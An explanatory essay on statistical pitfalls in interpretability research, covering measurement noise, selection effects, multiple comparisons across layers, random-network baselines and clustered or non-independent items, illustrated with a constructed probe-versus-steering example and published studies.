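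Noise can also push a correlation up if the two measures share it. When Li and Ni took both difficulty scores from the same training run, the errors in the two scores correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. They therefore used scores from different runs for their main result, a correlation over 50,000 images that rose from 0.64 to 0.88 after correction. The constructed example could have the same problem. If the researcher made the probe and the steering vector for each concept from the same texts, concepts with clearer texts would score higher on both measures, and part of the correlation would come from how well she wrote the texts.

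### Why surviving noise is not a sign of strength

Loken and Gelman (2017), in *Measurement error and the replication crisis*, warn against being especially impressed by a significant correlation between noisy measures just because noise usually weakens correlations. In their analogy, recounted by Replication Index, noise is a backpack, and a runner who is fast with it on would surely be faster without it. The analogy fails for published results because of the significance filter.

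Suppose the true values of two measures have a correlation of 0.60, and a study samples twelve concepts. If both measures are free of noise, Fisher's approximation gives a 55% chance of a significant result, and the significant correlations average about 0.72. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the population correlation between the recorded scores drops to 0.30. In the earlier power calculations for this case, significant correlations averaged about 0.67, which is still above the 0.60 between the true values. A researcher who corrected 0.67 upwards to account for noise would therefore move further from the true correlation.

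Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) disputes part of the argument. It reports that Loken and Gelman's simulation confuses sampling error with measurement error, and that noise weakens estimates, as textbooks predict, once measurement error is held constant across simulations. According to Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023), Gelman himself had posted a doctoral student's doubts about the code. The figures above partly fit this criticism, since noise lowered the average significant correlation from 0.72 to 0.67. But 0.67 is still too high, which supports the practical warning. The dispute is partly about terminology. In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) counted both small-sample variability and poor instruments as "noise", while his critic keeps them strictly separate.

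### How selecting concepts changes a correlation

Scores can fall without lowering a correlation. If every concept's probe accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, *r* would not change. The correlation can even rise when scores fall. Suppose the two recorded scores for the 48 constructed concepts correlate at 0.30, and the researcher keeps the 12 concepts with the highest probe accuracy. The expected correlation among those 12 is about 0.15. If probe accuracy has a reliability of 0.5 and she measures it again, the average for the 12 falls from 1.27 to 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, but the expected correlation rises to about 0.21 because the new scores are more spread out.

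A correlation depends on how the researcher picked the items. The table gives the expected correlation under several selection rules, each starting from a correlation of 0.30. The values assume normal distributions and a large supply of concepts, and correlations from individual sets of twelve would vary widely around them.

| Concepts the researcher keeps | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| All 48 | 0.30 |
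| The 6 highest and 6 lowest in probe accuracy | 0.47 |
| The 12 highest in probe accuracy | 0.15 |
| The 36 closest to the trend line | 0.46 |
| The 12 closest to the trend line | 0.86 |
| All except those below average on both measures | −0.07 |
| The 12 highest on the two measures combined | −0.38 |

Selecting on probe accuracy alone leaves the slope of the trend line and the scatter around it unchanged. Only the spread along the line changes. If *u* is the standard deviation of probe accuracy among the concepts she kept, divided by the standard deviation among all 48, the new correlation is

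$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Keeping the 6 highest and 6 lowest increases the spread to *u* = 1.70. This is extreme-group selection, and it can be reasonable. Steering experiments take more resources than probes, so a researcher might steer only the concepts that a probe reads best and worst. The design improves the chance of detecting a relationship, and Shanks, drawing on work by Preacher and colleagues, says it has considerable value when data are expensive to collect. But it is a mistake to quote the resulting *r* as if it described concepts in general, and measuring the same twelve concepts again wouldn't reveal the mistake. If probe accuracy has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation on retest is still 0.44. It returns to 0.30 only with new concepts from across the whole range.

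Keeping only the 12 concepts with the highest probe scores shrinks the spread of scores to *u* = 0.49, an effect called range restriction. A researcher who steers only concepts with good probes will probably find no significant correlation, because with 12 items a true correlation of 0.15 has only about a 7% chance of reaching significance.

If the researcher picks concepts because they fit the pattern, the correlation rises by an amount that depends on how many she drops. Dropping the quarter of the concepts that lie furthest from the trend line raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.46, and dropping more can bring it as close to 1 as she likes. Even if the two measures were uncorrelated, keeping the quarter of the concepts whose standardized scores agreed best would give her about 0.94. Few people would do this openly, but it is easier to do by accident, for instance by deciding that a concept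 with high probe accuracy and no steering effect must have had bad prompts, without asking the same about concepts that behaved as expected.

The negative values at the bottom of the table are cases of Berkson's paradox. If a concept can be selected for a high score on either measure, the selected concepts that are weak on one must be strong on the other, which produces a negative correlation among them. A reader's comment under *Why the tails come apart* gives SAT scores as an example. Math and verbal scores correlate positively across all students but negatively within a school, because each school tends to select students with similar totals.

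In the constructed example, one suspicion was that the researcher had kept concepts on which probing or steering already looked promising. That rule would have lowered the correlation, so it can't explain why 0.70 was too high. Choosing clear successes and clear failures could be part of the explanation. If the correlation over all concepts is 0.30, a sample of twelve random concepts has a correlation of 0.70 or more about 5% of the time, compared with about 14% for twelve concepts from the two extremes. (Both figures use Fisher's approximation, which is rough for two separate groups.) Discarding concepts that didn't fit the trend would make a correlation of 0.70 even more likely.

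### A precedent in research on unconscious cognition

Psychologists have long argued about selecting participants on a noisy score. In studies of unconscious learning or perception, participants do a task where a hidden pattern or a barely visible stimulus might help them, then take a test of whether they were aware of it. Often the group as a whole shows some awareness, so researchers look only at the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. If they still benefited, the researchers conclude that the effect was unconscious. Shanks traces the practice back more than a century and lists dozens of studies that rely on it.

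His objection is that participants with very low awareness scores include many who were aware but unlucky on the test. He demonstrated this with an earlier experiment he ran with Smyth. Forty people searched for a target on a screen, and they responded about 81 milliseconds faster when a layout was repeated. Afterwards they had to say where the target would have been. Guessing would give 25% correct, and the group scored 31%. Fourteen people scored at or below chance but still responded 116 milliseconds faster to repeated layouts, which by the usual reasoning would mean they had learned unconsciously.

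But the awareness test had two halves, and Shanks had used only the first to select the fourteen. On the second half, nine of them did better, two did worse and three did the same. Their average rose by 8 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 14), and they were no longer at chance. Scores fell by a similar amount among people who had scored high on the first half. The correlation between the halves, which estimates reliability, was only 0.37.

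Shanks also examined a well-known claim by Sklar and colleagues that people can do subtraction unconsciously. The researchers had excluded 25 of their 42 participants for being aware of the stimuli. Shanks calculated how large an effect regression alone would produce in the remaining 17, and the prediction fell just inside the 95% interval around the observed effect. He called the original result a "statistical inevitability", which is a stronger claim than the interval supports. With 17 people, the data fit regression alone but also fit a moderate unconscious effect, and Shanks cautions elsewhere in the article that agreement with the regression account doesn't rule out the alternative.

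Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the mean does not explain away non-conscious processing*, replied that the problem had been overestimated. Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022) answered in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* that selection biases the awareness scores, because the researcher uses them both to select people and to describe them. It does not bias the performance scores, provided that the errors in the two measures are independent. In that case, the selected people performed as well as they seemed to but were more aware than they seemed.

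The size of the error in awareness scores depends on their reliability. Rothkirch and colleagues simulated 50 people taking a deliberately noisy test, with a reliability of about 0.2. Eighteen scored below chance, but 14 of those had true scores above it. In real data on the layout-search task, they report reliabilities of about 0.53 in one set of experiments and 0.30 in another. Reliability was much higher in the subtraction experiments, at 0.7 to 0.9, and both sides agree that regression is not a concern when awareness is measured reliably. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose sorting participants by Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for no awareness with the evidence for some, and suggest that this may also prevent the regression effect. Requiring positive evidence of unawareness should at least exclude people whose scores are inconclusive.

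An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with concepts in place of people. Suppose she selects the concepts on which a probe scores no better than chance, finds that steering works on them, and concludes that a concept can be steerable without being readable. The steering effects may be real, but if probe accuracy is noisy, some of the concepts that seemed unreadable will prove readable when someone trains a probe on new texts.

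### Selecting on one measurement and testing on another

Shanks's main remedy applies directly here. The researcher chooses the items with one measurement and describes them with an independent one. She can do this with the existing test by using the odd-numbered texts for each concept to select items and the even-numbered ones to compute the reported score. Luck on the odd-numbered texts then doesn't affect the reported score.

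Splitting has a cost, because a score from fewer texts is noisier. If one measurement has a reliability of *R*, the average of *K* such measurements has a reliability of

$$R_K=\frac{K R}{1+(K-1)R}$$

If a score has a reliability of 0.5, halving the number of texts lowers its reliability to 0.33, doubling them raises it to 0.67, and quadrupling them raises it to 0.80. For concepts, writing more texts usually takes less work than adding more items, though it doesn't increase *n*.

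A second measurement also can't correct for an unrepresentative set. The twelve extreme concepts keep most of their inflated correlation on retest because they really do differ more than concepts in general. If a paper reports the number of candidates, the score used to select them, the cutoff, and the average and spread of that score among all the candidates, a reader can correct the correlation by replacing *u* with 1/*u* in the range formula. For the 6 highest and 6 lowest concepts, this changes 0.47 back to 0.30. No comparable correction is possible if the researcher dropped concepts because they looked wrong and kept no record of it.

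Avoiding selection on the scores is better still. Shanks recommends adjusting the experiment until the whole group is unaware, so that nobody has to be excluded. The nearest equivalent for concepts is to take the list from a source unrelated to either measure, such as a random sample from an existing inventory, and to keep every concept on it.

A researcher with selected scores and no second measurement can use shrinkage, which moves each score towards the mean by the amount she expects it to regress. With a reliability of 0.5, a concept 1.27 standard deviations above the mean gets an estimate of 0.64. Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage as one way to make the average scores of a circuit's connections more stable. Shrinkage doesn't change a correlation if every concept's score moves towards the mean by the same proportion, because *r* doesn't depend on scale. It can change *r* only when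 some concepts have noisier scores than others and so move proportionally further.

The researcher can also shrink the correlation itself. Suppose she believes that correlations of this kind are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale. The constructed correlation of 0.70 is 0.867 on that scale, with a standard error of 0.333. Weighting her prior belief and the data by their precision gives 0.388, or a correlation of 0.37. If she assumes a standard deviation of 0.6 instead, the shrunken correlation is 0.58. To choose between these standard deviations, she would need to know how large such correlations usually are, but the published ones have already been selected for statistical significance.

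## Choosing among layers, features and measures

Even if the researcher in the constructed example drew her concepts at random, she may have picked the strongest correlation among the 30 layers and several ways of scoring the steering effect. If so, the p-value she reported is not valid.

### How a search creates a correlation

Suppose probe accuracy and steering effect are unrelated at all 30 layers, and the correlation is tested at each one. Each test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant correlation would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

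The strongest correlation would usually also be large. In the table, "look" means one version of the analysis, and the correlations are absolute values.

| Independent looks | Chance of at least one p below 0.05 | Median strongest correlation, 12 items | Median strongest correlation, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
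| 100 | 99% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Doubling the number of concepts makes false correlations smaller but no less common, because the threshold for significance falls as the sample grows. If there were no true effect and a search tested 30 independent correlations, each over twelve concepts, the strongest would be at least as strong as the 0.70 in the constructed example in 29% of searches.

### Why neighbouring layers count as fewer looks

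Testing 30 layers amounts to fewer than 30 independent tests, because each layer usually changes the activations only slightly. A concept that is easy to read at layer 14 therefore tends to be easy to read at layer 15.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a small version of this, using two outcome measures that correlate at 0.50 and three tests, one on each measure and one on their average. At least one test gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, about the same as for two independent tests. For three independent tests, the rate would be 14.3%.

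As a rough illustration, suppose the 30 layers form six blocks of five, with nearly identical results within each block. The chance of a false positive drops from 79% to 26%, and the chance of a correlation of at least 0.70 drops from 29% to 7%. The effective number of independent tests depends on how closely the concepts' scores agree from layer to layer. If each layer's probe adds its own noise, for instance from a different random seed, the tests become more independent.

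### Choices that nobody reports

Researchers can easily describe their choice of layer, but Simmons and colleagues were more concerned with decisions that seldom appear in a paper. They simulated four of them: choosing between two outcome measures, adding ten observations per group after a non-significant result, deciding whether to control for gender, and deciding whether to drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%.

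They also used this kind of flexibility in a real experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The data were real and truthfully reported, but the song could not have caused the difference in age.

An interpretability researcher similarly chooses which token's activations to use, how strongly to apply the steering vector, whether to report Pearson's or Spearman's coefficient, and whether to leave out an odd concept. She may also add a few concepts when the p-value is 0.08. In one simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who started with ten observations per group and tested again after each new one, up to 50, found a false effect 22% of the time.

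Their remedy is for researchers to disclose every measure and condition, and to report the results with any excluded observations put back. They also ask reviewers to tolerate imperfect results, which is sensible because demanding tidy findings encourages people to search for them.

Disclosing every test may not be enough. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can run a single test and still have a multiple-comparisons problem if she would have run a different test on different data. In the constructed example, suppose she has two unrelated measures of steering and tests the second only if the first result is not significant. Her overall false-positive rate is about 10%, the same as if she always ran both tests, but whenever the first result is significant, she can truthfully report running only one.

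One of their real examples is a study of men's arm circumference and attitudes to economic redistribution. When the researchers used their Danish questionnaire with American participants, the result of interest was not significant. Two of the questions correlated poorly with the others in the American data, and the result became significant when the researchers dropped those two. Dropping unreliable questions is reasonable, but here the decision depended on the data.

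Gelman and Loken argue that every p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, though they acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticize a study for analyses nobody ran. We can't use their argument to calculate how wrong a particular p-value is, because nobody can count the analyses a researcher might have run. They consider the problem serious mainly when effects are small and measurements are noisy, and minor when effects and samples are large.

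### Choosing and estimating on the same items

Trying every layer is a good way to find where a model represents concepts most clearly. But it is a mistake to use the same concepts both to choose the best layer and to estimate the true correlation there. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or "double dipping", terms associated with a 2009 paper by Kriegeskorte and colleagues.

Picking the layer with the highest correlation overestimates the effect even when the effect is real. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 at each of 30 layers and the layers give independent results. With twelve concepts, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.75. If the same layer were tested on a second set of concepts, its correlation would tend to fall back towards 0.30. This is regression to the mean, caused here by selecting layers, rather than concepts, for their high scores.

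The researcher chose the layer by looking at these twelve concepts, so their correlation at that layer is biased upwards even if she carefully measured each probe's accuracy on new texts. Testing on new texts only shows whether a probe learned a concept or memorized its training examples.

### How to allow for the search

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer with one set of concepts and estimate the correlation with another. The second set gives an unbiased test of the search's result, even if the researcher has forgotten some of the choices she made, as long as she makes no new ones. However, this method needs more concepts. If she splits her original twelve into two groups of six, only a correlation stronger than 0.81 in the second group will be significant. Even with twelve new concepts, she would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.50 more than half the time.

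The colleague's twelve new concepts in the constructed example can serve this purpose if she kept the original layer and steering measure. Their correlation was close to zero, which fits the idea that the search produced the original 0.70, though twelve concepts are too few to rule out a moderate true correlation. If she picked the best layer again, her result would have the same bias as the first.

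A multiple-comparison correction uses the original concepts but sets a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 30 layers, the p-value must be below 0.0017, which with twelve concepts requires a correlation of about 0.80. The constructed correlation of 0.70 is far from significant after correction, because multiplying its p-value of 0.011 by 30 gives 0.34. The correction would also miss many real effects. If the true correlation at a given layer were 0.70, the chance of detecting it would fall from 74% to about 24%.

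The Holm–Bonferroni method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 30, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by 29, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts, which suits a search for a list of candidates. Bonferroni and Holm don't account for correlation between layers, so they are too strict when neighbouring layers give similar results.

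A permutation test can take that agreement into account if it repeats the whole search. The researcher shuffles the steering effects as before, but keeps each concept's 30 probe accuracies together, calculates the correlation at every layer and records only the strongest. If she does this *B* times, and the strongest shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one *m* times, the p-value is

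$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}$$

Shuffling keeps the probe accuracies together, so layers that are correlated in the real data stay correlated in the shuffled data, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate how many independent tests they amount to. In the constructed example, the correlation of 0.70 would have a p-value of about 0.29 if the layers were independent, 0.07 if they formed six blocks, and 0.01 if they were practically identical. Shuffling the data only at the winning layer would have given about 0.01 in all three cases.

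The shuffled analysis has to repeat every choice made in the real one, such as trying three steering measures or applying a rule for excluding odd concepts. It can't include a decision the researcher made by looking at a plot, because she can't program that decision. Neither the permutation test nor the corrections produce a better estimate of the correlation, which requires data from other concepts.

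### Explanations of a random network

These methods deal with chance, but an analysis can also find something in almost any network, even one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted emotional situations, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested.

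The paper's equivalent is BERT, a language model, with all its weights set to random values. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer they extracted principal components, the directions along which the sentences' activations varied most. They then correlated every component with whether the review was positive or negative, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

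With 300 sentences, any correlation stronger than 0.11 counts as significant, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. They expect that a correction would remove these correlations, and they call this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network.

A random network can have such effects because it still turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn that the activations for "dreadful" go with bad reviews even if the network computes nothing about sentiment. To measure how much training adds, the researchers trained probes on 100 randomized copies of each model and compared the real model's score with the scores from those copies. They used the permutation formula, with randomized networks in place of shuffles.

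For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT. Its probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer. This doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random networks. The researchers add that the other layers also contain information about parts of speech, much of which is available from the words themselves.

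The third test was whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from the model Pythia-160M. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. After the randomized layers, that fell to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last few layers, the trained model's advantage over the random ones was statistically strong, so training the layers does add information about location, but only a modest amount.

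*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the data, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher didn't correct for multiple comparisons.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the type she allows fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
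- A mismatch between measurement and claim: she shows that a probe can read a concept, for example, but claims that the network computes it.

The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Larger samples and corrections help with estimation error, and random baselines help with much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem because better statistics can't solve it.

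Its example is a network with two internal components that each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only one of the components and a circuit containing both each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Forcing the omitted component to 1 while the input is 0 does distinguish them, because the real network then outputs 1 while the one-component circuit predicts 0.

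The paper proposes several random baselines. A researcher can randomize the whole network, reinitialize one block of layers, shuffle the labels, or rotate the activations at random. A partly trained version of the model can also serve as a baseline, showing how much the later training contributed. Each baseline tests something different. For instance, a random rotation leaves the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, so it can test claims about individual neurons but not about what such a probe can detect. These tests can take little compute, since many of the baselines need no retraining and 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

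In the constructed example, the researcher could measure probe accuracy for the same twelve concepts in a randomized copy of her model and correlate it with the steering effects from the trained one. If that correlation were also about 0.70, the original correlation would probably reflect something about the concepts or the texts, such as how distinctive their vocabulary is, rather than how the trained model represents them. Correcting for the number of layers would not reveal this, and neither would testing more concepts, since the correlation might still hold.

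### Six concepts, then sixteen

In a forum study from July 2026, an independent researcher reported an unusually complete history of a search. The study compares average responses under two conditions and doesn't report a correlation across concepts, but a small sample and flexible analysis affect both kinds of result in much the same way.

The researcher built vectors in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, for a set of concepts such as elephants, secrecy and love. An Anthropic method finds the directions in a model's activations that hold what the model can report about itself. The researcher used this method to split each vector into a part within the leading directions and a remainder. After scaling both parts to the same length, the researcher added each separately to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The researcher predicted that it would notice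 only the part within the leading directions.

With six concepts and the 200 leading directions, the model's average probability of answering yes was 0.025 for the reportable part and 0.002 for the remainder. With sixteen concepts, the difference reversed to −0.046. If the sixteen included the original six with unchanged scores, the difference for the other ten averaged about −0.087, so the new concepts showed the opposite pattern on average.

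The researcher then found two problems. Random vectors produced a higher probability of "yes" than real concepts did, so that probability was a poor measure of whether the model recognized a concept. The 200 directions contained only about 6% of a typical concept vector, which left most of it in the supposedly unreportable part. The researcher switched to recording whether the model named the concept and tried a range of larger cutoffs. The split was cleanest with 2,000 directions, where the model named the concept 80% of the time for the reportable part and never for the remainder.

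Both changes were reasonable, and the random-vector result would have been a good reason to abandon the old measure even if the prediction had held. But the researcher looked for these problems only after the prediction failed. If the sixteen concepts had agreed with the first six, the study might well have ended there, with a measure that responds more strongly to noise than to concepts. This is the kind of fork Gelman and Loken describe.

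The final result is therefore exploratory. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a gap between 80% and zero, even after a search over several cutoffs, but some change of this kind was bound to appear. The remainder is the entire vector at a cutoff of zero, and the reportable part is the entire vector at the highest possible cutoff. If the model can name the concept from the entire vector, that ability must shift from the remainder to the reportable part somewhere between those cutoffs, even for directions that have nothing to do with reporting.

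A more informative result is that the model named the reportable part even though, according to the study, the remainder still held 70% of the original vector. A sweep with randomly chosen directions would show how unusual that is. The study also tested mixed vectors, which joined the reportable part of one concept to the remainder of another. In twelve trials the model named a concept three times, each time the one from the reportable part. That agrees with the theory, but if the model had been equally likely to name either concept, three out of three would happen one time in eight. The study justifies a confirmatory test with 2,000 directions, the naming measure and fresh concepts, but it doesn't yet establish 2,000 directions as the boundary of what the model can report.

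### A baseline that searches as widely as the researcher

Comparing the best result with an average random one makes the random baseline too easy to beat. Two apparent successes in a pilot study on extracting knowledge from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, were due to this mistake. The write-up is unreviewed, and a forum automatically rejected it under its rule against AI-assisted writing, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about language models.

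The pilot trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and checked them against a collection of verified facts. Forty-one features seemed to correspond to a specific class, such as humans, with at least 90% precision on new data, but 23 random directions passed the same test. With 24,576 candidates, a test with a 5% false positive rate would pass more than 1,200 by chance. No feature passed a stricter version of the test, which required it to outperform the best of 24,576 random directions.

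The stricter version also changed how the pilot measured a match and required each feature to fit one class clearly better than the others, so the drop from 41 successes to zero can't be attributed to the wider baseline alone. Each feature had only about eight usable activations, which is the likely reason for finding nothing, according to the write-up. The original 41 successes were unsupported, but the zero doesn't show that the features are meaningless.

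The pilot's other success that didn't hold up is a simpler example of the problem. For each of 13 programming idioms, the pilot searched roughly 396,000 directions, one per neuron, for any that promoted the idiom's words. All 13 searches passed a threshold fixed in advance, but the baseline was only 500 random directions, about 800 times fewer. When compared with an equal number of random directions, the neurons did between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well. Fixing the threshold in advance didn't help, because it relied on a baseline with far fewer chances to succeed.

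### Syntax probes in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models whose activations reveal more about sentence structure also perform better on grammar. This relationship is much like the one in the constructed example, with models as the items. For each of 32 open models, the researchers trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured performance with BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences with one grammatical sentence in each pair, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

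They avoided circularity by choosing layers without using the BLiMP scores. For two of the probes, they picked each model's best layer by its accuracy on a separate collection of parsed sentences, and they reused one of these choices for the third. They also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction across the 13 grammatical phenomena that BLiMP covers.

None of the probes significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. Among the individual phenomena, only anaphor agreement (whether a word like "herself" matches the noun it refers to) was significantly linked to any probe, and only to two of the three. The corrected p-values were 0.019 and 0.002, and the reported fits correspond to correlations of about 0.54 and 0.62.

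Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this link is real, partly because a control probe had an equally strong link to a grammar test. They trained this probe to recover how similar two words are in an older set of word vectors that ignores context, which should have little to do with syntax. It still predicted performance on irregular word forms, with a correlation of about 0.57 and a corrected p-value of 0.009.

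But the control's equally strong correlation was with a different phenomenon. For anaphor agreement, Agarwal and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 1.0 for the control, and both syntax probes stayed significant when they added the control to the model. The control is therefore a general reason for caution, but it doesn't explain this link. They also suggest that the link could come from scores bunched near 100%. The two syntax probes aren't fully independent evidence, because one is a variant of the other and their scores are strongly correlated. Agarwal and colleagues also corrected the p-values for each probe separately. Multiplying them by three to account for all the probes gives 0.057 and 0.006, so only the second result would stay significant. Testing the link on new models would be better than adjusting the p-values further.

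Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing does not predict performance at all is also too strong. For their main probe, the overall correlation is about 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57. By Fisher's approximation, a single test on 32 models would detect a true correlation of 0.30 about 38% of the time, or about 11% of the time at the strictest threshold for 13 phenomena. Even these figures depend on treating the models as independent, although the set includes four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

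## What the items represent and whether they are independent

The 32 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested are fewer than 32 independent draws from the population of language models, because models from the same family share a design and usually their training data. Treating the models as independent when calculating confidence intervals and p-values can therefore overstate the evidence. The items also need to cover the population. If they all come from one part of it, the correlation may be accurate there and wrong elsewhere.

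### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher has *k* clusters of *m* items each, so *n* = *km*. Items in the same cluster share a component with variance σ²ᵤ, and each item adds a component of its own with variance σ²ₑ. The average over all items then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}$$

Adding items to the existing clusters shrinks only the second term. The within-cluster correlation ρ is the shared component's fraction of the total variance, σ²ᵤ/(σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑ). The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

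$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0, every item counts in full, and if ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one item.

This formula is for an average. In a test of whether two measures are correlated, ρ is roughly the product of the two measures' separate within-cluster correlations, so clustering in only one of them has little effect on the test.

Suppose twelve models come from three families of four, with a within-family correlation of 0.9 on both measures. The product of the two correlations is 0.81, so the effective sample size is 12/(1 + 3 × 0.81), or 3.5. Adding four more models to each family doubles *n* but raises the effective sample size only to 3.6. Adding three new families of four instead would raise it to 7.0.

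The same applies to concepts. If the twelve concepts in the constructed example were six pairs of near-copies, with a within-pair correlation of 0.8 on both measures, they would count as about 7.3 independent concepts. The confidence interval around the correlation of 0.70 would widen to roughly −0.08 to 0.95, and the p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.07. A dozen items are too few to estimate the within-pair correlation well, so a cautious researcher would average the scores within each pair and report *n* = 6.

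Counting prompts as items is a worse mistake. Suppose the researcher tests 100 prompts for each of her twelve concepts and enters all 1,200 as separate points, so each concept's probe accuracy appears 100 times. If concepts account for a fifth of the variance in steering effects across prompts, and probe accuracy is unrelated to steering, the standard test will give a significant result roughly two times in three. If she first averages the steering effects within each concept, the false positive rate returns to 5%, with *n* = 12.

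### Replication rates in conversation data

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) checked whether findings that remain significant after correcting for clustering replicate more often. The study covers 11,639 exchanges from 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. Schessl correlated 66 measures of each exchange with three labels for manipulative behaviour, but didn't examine model internals.

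Nearby exchanges resemble each other more than distant ones, so Schessl used a time-series formula instead of the one for clusters. The formula multiplies *n* by (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each value and the one before it. For running totals, ρ was 0.93, so the 11,639 exchanges counted as about 435 independent ones. Schessl also ran a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations, and called a finding cluster-robust only if it was significant by both methods. Of the 81 associations that passed an ordinary test with a correction for multiple comparisons, 47 were cluster-robust.

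To test replication, Schessl searched 152 conversations and held back the other 50. In the held-back set, 25 of 44 cluster-robust findings (57%) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 9 of 30 findings (30%) that had passed only the ordinary test.

This is a good argument for correcting, though the gap has other possible causes. Findings that pass a stricter test tend to have stronger evidence, so they would replicate more often anyway. The 74 findings also aren't independent, because they come from the same conversations and from overlapping measures. The correction also treats conversations as independent, even though five people produced all of them.

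Some of the 42% of findings that failed the correction were probably real, although Schessl's subtitle suggests they may be spurious. If none were real, only about 2.5% should have been significant again in the same direction, far below the observed 30%. The evidence for a finding that fails the correction is weaker than it seemed, but the finding can still be true.

### Treating items as random

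Psychologists who study language had a similar problem with words. Suppose forty people each read the same twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and nearly all of them recognize the nouns faster. A test across people will be highly significant, but the people may agree only because these particular nouns happen to be shorter than the verbs.

According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it prominent in 1973 with *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The argument runs as follows:

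1. The researcher makes a claim about a population of items, such as nouns in general, but tests only some of them.
2. Items differ in ways that have nothing to do with the hypothesis, and these differences affect the scores.
3. A researcher who chose other items would therefore get a somewhat different result, even with unlimited participants.
4. A test across participants alone treats the items as fixed, as if every repetition would use the same ones, so it leaves out this source of error.
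5. Its p-value therefore overstates the evidence for the claim about the population.

The same argument applies to interpretability, with prompts in place of participants and concepts in place of nouns. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that tests across only participants or only items can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

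One remedy, min F′, combines the two tests into one, but Forster and Dickinson found it very conservative when items differ little. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models instead, which estimate several sources of variation together. For the constructed example, such a model could be

$$y_{ij}=a+b\,x_i+u_i+e_{ij}$$

where *yᵢⱼ* is the steering effect for concept *i* on prompt *j*, and *xᵢ* is the concept's probe accuracy. The term *uᵢ* is the concept's own departure from the trend, which the model treats as a random draw, and *eᵢⱼ* is the variation between prompts. The uncertainty in the slope *b* then depends mainly on how many concepts there are. With equal numbers of prompts per concept, this gives practically the same answer as averaging the prompts first. The model is more useful when the numbers are unequal or when the same prompts serve several concepts.

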